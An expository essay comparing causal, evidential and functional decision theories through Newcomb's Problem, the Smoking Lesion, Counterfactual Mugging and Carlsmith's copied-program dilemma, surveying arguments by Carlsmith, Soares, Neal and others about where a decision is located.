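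The six theories also differ in what an agent would have to measure to apply them. For EDT, she could watch similar agents and record their acts and outcomes. For CDT, someone would have to assign acts to those agents at random, in a way the Predictor couldn't foresee. For updateless CDT, someone would have to randomly assign decision rules instead. For FDT, MacDermott and colleagues can't describe a suitable experiment even in principle, because nobody has a formal theory of logical effects. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since it requires only correlations and seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that philosophers consider questionable, such as the Smoking Lesion.

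### Choosing for a copy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, uses a twin Prisoner's Dilemma to argue that an agent can control things she has no causal influence on. You are a deterministic AI program that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy you perfectly, move the copy far away and give both of you exactly the same inputs, including a room with a whiteboard. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for yourself:

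| | Copy sends | Copy takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You send | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's Problem, with the copy's choice in place of the contents of the closed box. CDT recommends taking the $1,000, because nothing you do can affect the copy's choice in time.

Carlsmith thinks this is crazy. Whatever you write on your whiteboard will also appear on the copy's, so you couldn't make the two boards differ even if someone offered you ten million dollars. Since you and the copy will choose the same thing, the only available outcomes are $1,000,000 and $1,000. The same reasoning extends to the past. If someone saved a copy of you on Monday and later runs it with the inputs you receive on Friday, it will do what you do on Friday. You can't change what Monday's program was always going to do, but according to Carlsmith, in a practical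 sense you decide it on Friday.

You and the copy each care only about your own money, so under CDT you should take the $1,000 whichever one you are. Being unsure which one you are therefore gives you no causal reason to leave the $1,000, although it did give Aaronson's chooser one.

Some readers complained that Carlsmith had confused control with correlation. Two atoms that start in the same state will move the same way, but neither causes the other to move. Another reader thought CDT isn't meant for cases with perfect twins, because each twin can predict the other's choice from its own. Schwarz rejects FDT's advice even in the twin case.

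The familiar problem of logical counterfactuals raises a more technical objection. If both programs in fact take the $1,000, neither could have sent the million, so supposing that you send it proves nothing about the copy. Carlsmith rules out mismatched choices because the program is deterministic, but determinism also rules out one of the two matching outcomes. He therefore needs a reason to treat the program's answer as open while holding the match fixed. Placing the decision at the program's output allows this, but a causal decision theorist places it at the act.

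Soares agreed with Carlsmith about cooperating but not about how to describe it. In his view, if two exact copies have seen the same things, there is no further fact about which of them is you. "You" refers to both, so it isn't surprising that both bodies move when you act. If two people share only a way of making decisions, that procedure governs them both, and neither controls the other.

Soares illustrated this with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but one who goes alone gets nothing. He and Carlsmith would probably reach the same answer by the same simple calculation. But if they each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for matching, their pictures probably wouldn't match, because a drawing depends on much more of a person's mind. A Predictor might likewise know how many boxes Soares will take but not what he would draw. He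 would say that his decision algorithm, rather than he himself, controlled the Predictor's forecast.

Carlsmith suspected that this was partly a question of how to talk. But Soares's distinction also helps an agent judge how far to trust a correlation, since a copy of her decision procedure may match her choice of boxes without matching anything on her whiteboard. One reader added that a Predictor might know what CDT and FDT each recommend without knowing which theory you will adopt. In that case, if you are still deciding between the theories, its forecast gives you no reason to prefer FDT.

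Soares handles imperfect predictors by splitting the problem into cases, and the method also works for an imperfect copy. If the copy matches your choice 90% of the time, you can treat this as an 80% chance of a perfect match and a 20% chance that the copy tosses a coin. Sending the money gains you $999,000 in the first case and costs you $1,000 in the second, so the average gain is $799,000. Carlsmith doubted that such a split is always legitimate, and Soares agreed that it works only in simple problems where nothing depends on why the match failed.

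Nesov pointed out in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that a policy can determine which copies exist as well as what they do. He imagined five distant rooms, numbered 1 to 5 on the outside. The copies all write the same whole number on their blackboards, and a room contains a copy only if the room's number is within 1 of the number written. A policy of writing 3 puts copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4, while a policy of writing 7 leaves every room empty. Nesov preferred to think of the agent as the algorithm because, if the policy is to write 7, there is no copy to make the choice.

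### The four points in the three problems

The table below shows what happens when an agent places her decision at each of the four points and intervenes there. The inner state has two rows because the verdict depends on when that state occurs. The Smoking Lesion involves no prediction, so the timing makes no difference there.

| Decision point | Newcomb's Problem | Smoking Lesion | Counterfactual Mugging, after tails |
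| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act | Both boxes | Smoke | Refuse |
| Inner state, set after the prediction | Both boxes | Smoke | Refuse |
| Inner state, set before the prediction | One box | Smoke | Pay if she uses the odds from before the toss |
| Output of the computation | One box | Smoke | Refuse under TDT, pay under FDT |
| Policy | One box | Smoke | Pay if she uses the odds from before the toss |

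In Newcomb's Problem, the verdict changes as soon as the forecast depends on the decision point. In Counterfactual Mugging, moving the decision point is necessary but not sufficient. The agent must also go back to the odds she had before the toss, as UDT does in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Paying rather than refusing changes her expected payoff by these amounts:

| | She holds tails fixed | She gives heads and tails equal weight |
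| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision at the act | −$100 | −$50 |
| Decision at the output or policy | −$100 | +$4,950 |

If she only restores the odds, the forecast still doesn't depend on her act, and she expects to lose $100 half the time. If she only moves the decision point, the forecast changes, but she has already ruled out the case in which the forecast would earn her anything. Anyone who argues that she should pay must therefore defend both changes.

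The second change also leaves open which earlier state of knowledge to use. Carlsmith asks whether an agent should go back to what she knew as a child, or before she was born, and doubts that there is a good way to choose. In versions that use a digit of pi, she may never have known about the game without also knowing the digit.

In the Smoking Lesion, the verdict is the same in every row. The lesion may affect the agent's brain, her desires or even which computation she runs, but none of these affects whether she has the lesion. Moving the inner state back to her birth wouldn't change the verdict unless something examined that state and gave her the lesion accordingly.

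In a LessWrong variant, an evil Omega predicts before your birth whether you will smoke, and gives you the lesion if it predicts that you will. Suppose Omega is right 90% of the time and the lesion causes cancer at the usual rates. If the decision is at the output, the agent should abstain, because smoking is worth −891,000 and abstaining −108,000. If the decision is at the act, smoking is still better by 1,000. So when the lesion depends on a prediction, the better choice depends on where the decision is placed, as in Newcomb's Problem.

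The agents in the table all intervene. In the ordinary lesion case, an agent can place her decision at the act and still abstain if she conditions on the act, treating it as evidence of the lesion, as simple EDT does. She can also abstain with the decision at her policy if having that policy is evidence of the lesion, as in Neal's version, where the lesion affects people's decision rules. The Smoking Lesion therefore tests whether to intervene or condition, which is a separate question from where to place the decision.

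To check what depends on a choice, Carlsmith suggests imagining that you play many rounds for toy money and choose however you like. With a good enough Predictor, you would find the closed box full whenever you took one box and empty whenever you took both. In the lesion version, half of all people have the lesion, and you are born a million times and never smoke. If the correlation held however you played, you would be born without the lesion every time. You would then seem to control whether you had it, and Carlsmith is no longer sure that abstaining would be foolish. He thinks it may be more accurate to say that the correlation would break down once you could play however you liked, as it should if the lesion doesn't depend on any of the four decision points.

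## When placing the decision dissolves the disagreement

One-boxers and two-boxers may be answering different questions if the answer to Newcomb's Problem depends on where a theory places the decision. One LessWrong writer argues that they are, at least when the Predictor never makes a mistake. On this view, one-boxers are right about a choice made before the forecast and two-boxers about a choice made after it, though the later choice doesn't exist when the Predictor is perfect.

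### The program and the buttons

The argument goes through three variations on the problem:

1. You write a program that will choose between the boxes. A human programmer, who never misreads code, puts the million in the closed box only if your program takes one box.
2. Your program faces a long series of boxes. The programmer filled some of them after reading your code, and chance filled the rest. Before each choice, your program learns which kind it is facing.
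3. A virus stops anyone from running your program. You hand in the code anyway and sit at a screen that shows which kind of box comes next, with one button for "one box" and another for "both". Someone checks your presses against your code, and if any of them differ, you have to start again.

Both camps would submit the same programs. In the first variation, the program takes one box. In the second, the program takes one box if the programmer filled it and both boxes if chance did. In the third, both camps would press the buttons their program specifies. The writer infers that pressing a button isn't a decision, because you already decided when you wrote the code and are now carrying that decision out.

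The writer proposes, as a general rule, that no decision point may come after the moment when all of an agent's later acts become inevitable. From then on, she counts as part of the environment. It doesn't matter whether an unbreakable commitment or the laws of physics made her acts inevitable. If a Predictor can scan her and forecast her choice perfectly, that choice is already inevitable by the time of the scan, so she decides nothing when she faces the boxes. She decided the last time she thought about a problem of this kind, which need not have been Newcomb's. Someone who concluded years ago that being rational means winning had, in effect, already chosen one box.

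A convinced one-boxer might change her mind in front of the boxes and take both. The writer says she would find only $1,000, because she was never really a one-boxer. She is like a program with one line that answers "one box" when someone asks about the problem and another that takes both boxes when it faces them, and the Predictor reads both lines. The writer says that whether people can choose what they believe is a real question, but not one about decision theory.

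In another of the writer's examples, the decision does come after the prediction. The Predictor has scanned you, but its instrument for detecting outside influences is broken, so it filled the boxes according to what you would do if left alone. You phone two decision theorists, one from each camp, and promise to do whatever they agree on. They agree that you should take both boxes, because the choice is now theirs and nobody has predicted it. TDT supports this answer, since the contents of the closed box depend on your computation, not theirs.

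The step from the buttons to Newcomb's Problem is weaker than it looks. A two-boxer has an ordinary causal reason to press the buttons her program specifies, because she will have to start again if she doesn't. If nobody checked her presses and she could keep whatever they won, then under CDT she should press "both" every time, whatever her program specified. In Newcomb's Problem, nobody makes her start again. The perfect forecast is supposed to replace that requirement by making any mismatch impossible, but people disagree about whether that leaves her without a choice.

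The agreement about programs isn't new either. Yudkowsky noted in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that causal decision theorists would precommit to taking one box before the Predictor examined them. The new claim is that they have no further decision to make after the examination.

### Earlier attempts to dissolve the problem

Mackie doubted in 1977 that any situation could fit the description of Newcomb's Problem, and he also doubted there was much point in asking what to do in it. Neal reports that Mackie considered the question "idle" if the chooser's character already determines her choice, and made a weaker claim if her character doesn't determine it rigidly. The philosopher J. L. Pollock thought that taking both boxes would be right if you had a choice, but that whatever the Predictor detects in you might leave you without one.

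Wolfgang Spohn (2011) kept the choice but moved it earlier. On Neal's account, Spohn thinks you decided before the forecast even if you had never considered the question, because thinking about it only reveals a view you already held. Your decision can then causally influence the forecast, which would give even a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box. *The philosopher's paradox*, the source of the game-show story that Neal repaired, lists many defenders of one-boxing but describes only Spohn's reasoning as directly relevant to its own. The paper argues, according to Neal, that the final choice results from a process that began before the forecast.

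Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, lets the chooser be unsure of the order of events. She takes one box if her confidence in the Predictor, measured by the probability she assigns to the order of moves, is above a threshold. With the usual payoffs, such a threshold can be low. If the Predictor fills the box after she chooses, taking one box gains her $999,000, and if the Predictor has already filled it, taking one box costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better if she gives the first possibility a probability above 0.1%. But the standard problem specifies the order, so she gives that possibility zero probability if she believes the description.

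A comment on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* removes an outcome instead of a decision. If the Predictor is always right, nobody can take both boxes when the million is there, so the dominance argument includes an outcome that cannot happen. It is hard to say where this reasoning should stop. A reader of Carlsmith objected, in the case of the copied program, that once you know what a deterministic agent will do, every outcome but one is impossible.

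Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, denies that the problem has a right answer. He calls this a "no-box" view and considers the puzzle a pseudo-problem. Richard Jeffrey had reached a similar conclusion in 2004, long after he proposed ratifiability. He no longer considered Newcomb's Problem a genuine decision problem, and compared it to M. C. Escher's staircase, which climbs in a loop back to where it started.

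Slezak thinks the flaw lies in trying to include a forecast of your own decision in the reasoning that produces it. Suppose you choose the opposite of whatever the Predictor expects, and the Predictor expects whatever you choose. Then you choose the opposite of what you choose. He compares this to the Liar paradox, which concerns a sentence that is false if it is true and true if it is false. In his view, the Predictor disguises the fact that you are playing a game against yourself.

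This contradiction would arise for someone trying to outwit the Predictor, but neither camp is trying to do that. A one-boxer is happy for the Predictor to be right, and a two-boxer takes both boxes whatever it expects. In Slezak's version, the Predictor is also right only 95% of the time, so doing the opposite of what it expects would be difficult but not contradictory.

Slezak has a better argument against separating a commitment from the choice itself. The philosopher Burgess suggested that you could influence the common cause of your choice and the forecast by committing to one box. Slezak replies that a reliable Predictor would forecast what you actually choose, not an earlier intention that you might abandon. He thinks only your brain state at the moment of decision matters. The LessWrong argument about the programmer and the buttons places the decision before the scan, so the two attempts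 to dissolve the problem differ on when the chooser decides.

*Why one-box?*, a LessWrong dialogue by someone who sympathized with both camps, distinguishes winning agents from winning decisions. Its two-boxer agrees that one-boxing agents end up richer, and that you should adopt a theory that takes one box in all *future* Newcomb problems. But she credits a decision only with the winnings it causes, and by that standard taking both boxes is the winning decision. The dialogue concludes that if the one-boxer answers that this is pointless to measure, the two don't really disagree.

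One commenter replied that the dispute isn't only about words, because two-boxers think a person who actually faces the boxes should take both. That seems right. Two people could use "agent" and "decision" the same way and agree on who gets rich, yet still choose differently, one taking one box and the other taking both.

### Whether a foreseeable choice is still a choice

Another LessWrong writer blames the puzzle on free will. On this account, you don't perform an act freely if someone can predict it better than chance however hard you try to prevent them. Someone who correctly predicts that you will get out of bed tomorrow hasn't shown that you lack free will, because you weren't trying to prove them wrong. But suppose someone bets you $100,000 that they can predict which side of the bed you will get out of each day for a month with over 75% accuracy. If they win despite your efforts to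 be unpredictable, you weren't choosing the side freely.

By this test, a person who faces a Predictor isn't free, so asking what she should choose makes no more sense than asking what an already wired circuit should output. If she is free, perhaps because somebody lied to her about the Predictor, she should take both boxes.

A reader answered with the example of a calculator that adds 71 and 12. The display will certainly show 83, but the arithmetic makes it do so, even if a second calculator predicts the result. Likewise, a person's reasoning produces her choice, and she can't know what she will choose until she has done the reasoning. If someone told her the forecast first, she could do the opposite, so a Predictor can be sure of staying right only if it doesn't tell her.

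The writer was not persuaded, saying that decision theory is about which of several available options to pick at a certain time, and that on the calculator view only one option was ever available. The reader's position is a form of compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier events made it inevitable. But a compatibilist doesn't have to take one box. Neal cites Joyce, who defends CDT, as explaining how free choice fits the conditions of Newcomb's Problem. If Joyce is right, the chooser does decide in front of the boxes, and the original question still has to be answered.

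The rule about inevitable acts also proves too much. If the laws of physics make every event inevitable, then people's acts were inevitable long before anyone scanned their brains, and nobody ever decides anything, including which program to submit. The argument works only if choices are open before the scan and closed after it, but scanning a brain doesn't make its later behavior any more inevitable. Neal similarly objects to Pollock that if some property of yours forces your choice, it does so whether or not a Predictor uses it. A defender of the rule could suppose that chance kept your choice open until just before the scan, but that would be an addition to the story.

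Neal answers Spohn by saying that people can reconsider a view they held and reach a quite different conclusion. This is a good reply to the claim that deliberation only reveals what you already think, but it doesn't help against a perfect Predictor, which would have foreseen the change of mind. Neal leaves that case aside because he doesn't see how such a Predictor could exist in the real world, or how a chooser could be certain it was perfect.

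*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) points out that Nozick also required only high accuracy, not perfection, in order to exclude backward causation. The LessWrong writer who proposed the buttons considers the perfect case important because a Predictor's accuracy can get as close to 100% as you like without changing the nature of the problem. Under the writer's own rule, however, the problem does change when accuracy goes from nearly perfect to perfect. If even one chooser in ten thousand can surprise the Predictor, the scan didn't make every choice inevitable, so the reason for removing the decision point no longer applies.

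The LessWrong page *Newcomb's Problem* suggests replacing the Predictor with a skilled human psychologist who is right 65% of the time. EDT and CDT still conflict at that accuracy, and the chooser can plainly surprise the psychologist.

The writer who blamed free will advises someone who isn't sure whether her act is predetermined to take both boxes. If it is predetermined, nothing she seems to choose matters, and if it isn't, she should take both. This is the dominance argument again, with "predetermined or free" in place of "full or empty", so an argument meant to dissolve the dispute instead supports two-boxing. One-boxers will reject the claim that her choice doesn't matter if it is predetermined, because among people whose choices the Predictor foresees, those who take one box get the million.

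Zhanglyu Li and Frank Zenker also deny that Newcomb's Problem is a real dilemma, in a paper whose abstract appears in Warsaw University of Technology's *New publication in Synthese*. But they say that attempts to exclude the problem from rational choice theory have failed. According to Neal, Wolpert and Benford proposed that the problem is incompletely specified. In one reading, the forecast tends to match the choice, and in the other, the two are statistically independent. Neal replies that the second reading leaves out the problem's defining feature, the Predictor's skill. Two-boxers accept that the forecast and the choice are correlated and deny only that the choice causes the forecast.

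When the chooser randomizes, there is a real gap between deciding and acting. In an example of Neal's, half of a population take one box with a probability of 80%, and the other half with a probability of 20%. A Predictor that can tell the groups apart expects one box from the first group and two from the second, and is right 80% of the time. The forecast depends on the odds you chose, so if you have settled on 80%, you can work out that the million is there before you know which act your random method will select. Nozick's version excludes such cases, a restriction that Neal considers unmotivated.

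### Why you may be the simulation

Neal reduces the disagreement while still placing the decision at the act. He argues that sorting people into categories could not predict their choices with, say, 99.99% accuracy. A choice might depend on whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. To foresee such things, the Predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts and surroundings in detail. Neal assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which anything that works the way a mind does is a mind. On that view the simulation is conscious, and while you are deliberating you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person.

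Aaronson had argued along these lines in 2005, and Neal works out the case in more detail. He gives each possibility a probability of one half and assumes that you want the real person to get the money even if you are the simulation. As in Aaronson's version, taking one box costs $1,000 if you are real and gains $1,000,000 if you are the simulation. With *R* for the Predictor's accuracy, the advantage of taking one box is:

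```
CDT:  ½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000  =  499,500
EDT:  999,000 × R
```

Both theories therefore recommend taking one box. The EDT figure is almost twice as large when *R* is close to 1 because EDT treats your choice as evidence that your other self will also take one box, while CDT counts only what one of you causes. If both of you take one box, the total gain over both taking two is 2 × 499,500 = 999,000.

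Neal admits you could say this violates the problem's conditions, since you no longer know that the Predictor filled the boxes before you chose. In that case, he thinks a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect Predictor is impossible. Either way, he concludes that the intuitive appeal of taking one box from such a Predictor is no argument against CDT. With a moderately accurate Predictor that sorts people into categories, the theories still conflict, and he sides with CDT.

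The argument depends heavily on what you would care about if you were the simulation. If you would care only about your simulated self, your choice can affect your welfare only if you are real, so CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference to the real person bizarre, because the two of you have nearly identical thoughts and you are never sure which one you are. Other possibilities come up in the discussion of Aaronson's lecture, including a simulation that receives the opposite reward to the real person. The suggestion there is to focus on the real person's money, because that is the only payoff the problem specifies.

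Like Aaronson's, the argument applies only to Predictors that create a second mind. The programmer in the first variation can read a one-line program that always takes one box and predict its choice perfectly, and nobody would think this creates a conscious copy. Neal limits his claim to human choosers. He agrees that a Predictor could easily copy an AI running on an ordinary computer, but he isn't sure whether running it twice creates two conscious beings or one, or whether the right choice for an AI is the same as for a person. He notes that quantum physics forbids copying a person's physical state exactly, so even a simulation of a person couldn't be perfect.

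The website Constructor Theory makes a similar argument about an automaton that wants puppies instead of money, and it also considers a chooser with free will. It defines free will as the capacity to create knowledge, and nobody can have knowledge before someone creates it. A perfect simulation seems compatible with this, since the simulation could create the knowledge first.

Some one-boxers think of the real and simulated choosers as a single person who must choose the same way both times. Neal offers a counterexample in which the Predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority. If every version of you independently takes one box with a probability of about 99.983%, the real you can expect $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if every version always took one box. The extra money comes from the times when the real you takes both boxes and most of the simulations take only one.

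### The same methods in the other two problems

If both camps had to submit a program before the coin toss in Counterfactual Mugging, they would submit one that pays, because paying is worth $4,950 on average. A causal decision theorist who already knew that the coin had landed tails would submit a program that refuses, for the same reason that Son-of-CDT takes both boxes from a Predictor that has already made its forecast. The camps therefore agree on which program to submit only if the question also specifies when to submit it.

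A perfect Predictor doesn't remove the later choice either. In Newcomb's Problem, nobody can leave with $1,001,000 if the Predictor is always right, so you could rule out that outcome. But if the Predictor asks you for $100 after the coin lands tails, you can refuse without making any forecast false. It would have expected you to refuse and so would have paid you nothing on heads. The Predictor also doesn't need to examine you when the coin lands tails, so the rule about inevitable acts may have no scan to refer to.

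Neal's method works better here, and some of Nesov's readers had already used a version of it. If the Predictor runs a simulation only when the coin lands heads, and tells the simulation that it landed tails, anyone who hears the request is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Paying is then worth $4,950 on average, the same as before the toss. A causal decision theorist who accepts these assumptions doesn't know how the coin landed, so she can pay without ignoring anything she knows.

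Neither method helps much with the Smoking Lesion, which involves no forecast or simulation. If everyone with the lesion had to smoke and no one else could, the rule would leave the agent nothing to decide once she had the lesion or lacked it. The same rule removes the later choice in Newcomb's Problem, but it leaves an earlier choice that brings a million dollars. In the Smoking Lesion, no earlier choice of the agent's would have prevented the lesion. If the correlation is imperfect, she can still choose, but CDT and simple EDT disagree about the program just as they disagree about the act.

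### Standing in front of the boxes

The two camps therefore agree about which program to install before the Predictor makes its forecast, but disagree about what to do after the Predictor has gone, when you have no program to submit. A LessWrong reply to one of these discussions distinguishes choosing an act in the moment from choosing what kind of agent to be, and argues that no single theory has to do best at both. Many causal decision theorists already separate the two questions, while defenders of FDT think one answer should settle both.

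Someone could still hold that the question about the moment makes no sense when the Predictor is perfect. The writer who proposed the buttons ends with a case that makes this hard to accept. This time the Predictor has scanned you, your two friends and every book you might consult, and has foreseen everything you will learn from them. You think about phoning your friends again, but you expect them to argue, and you realize it doesn't matter, because you settled the question years ago when you last read about the problem.

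Yet if you did phone your friends and were willing to follow their advice, it would decide how many boxes you took, so the Predictor would have forecast it and filled the closed box accordingly. Your friends would then disagree about what to tell you, for the same reasons as before. The one-boxer would point out that people whose friends tell them to take one box leave with a million dollars, and the two-boxer would point out that the money is already there or it isn't.
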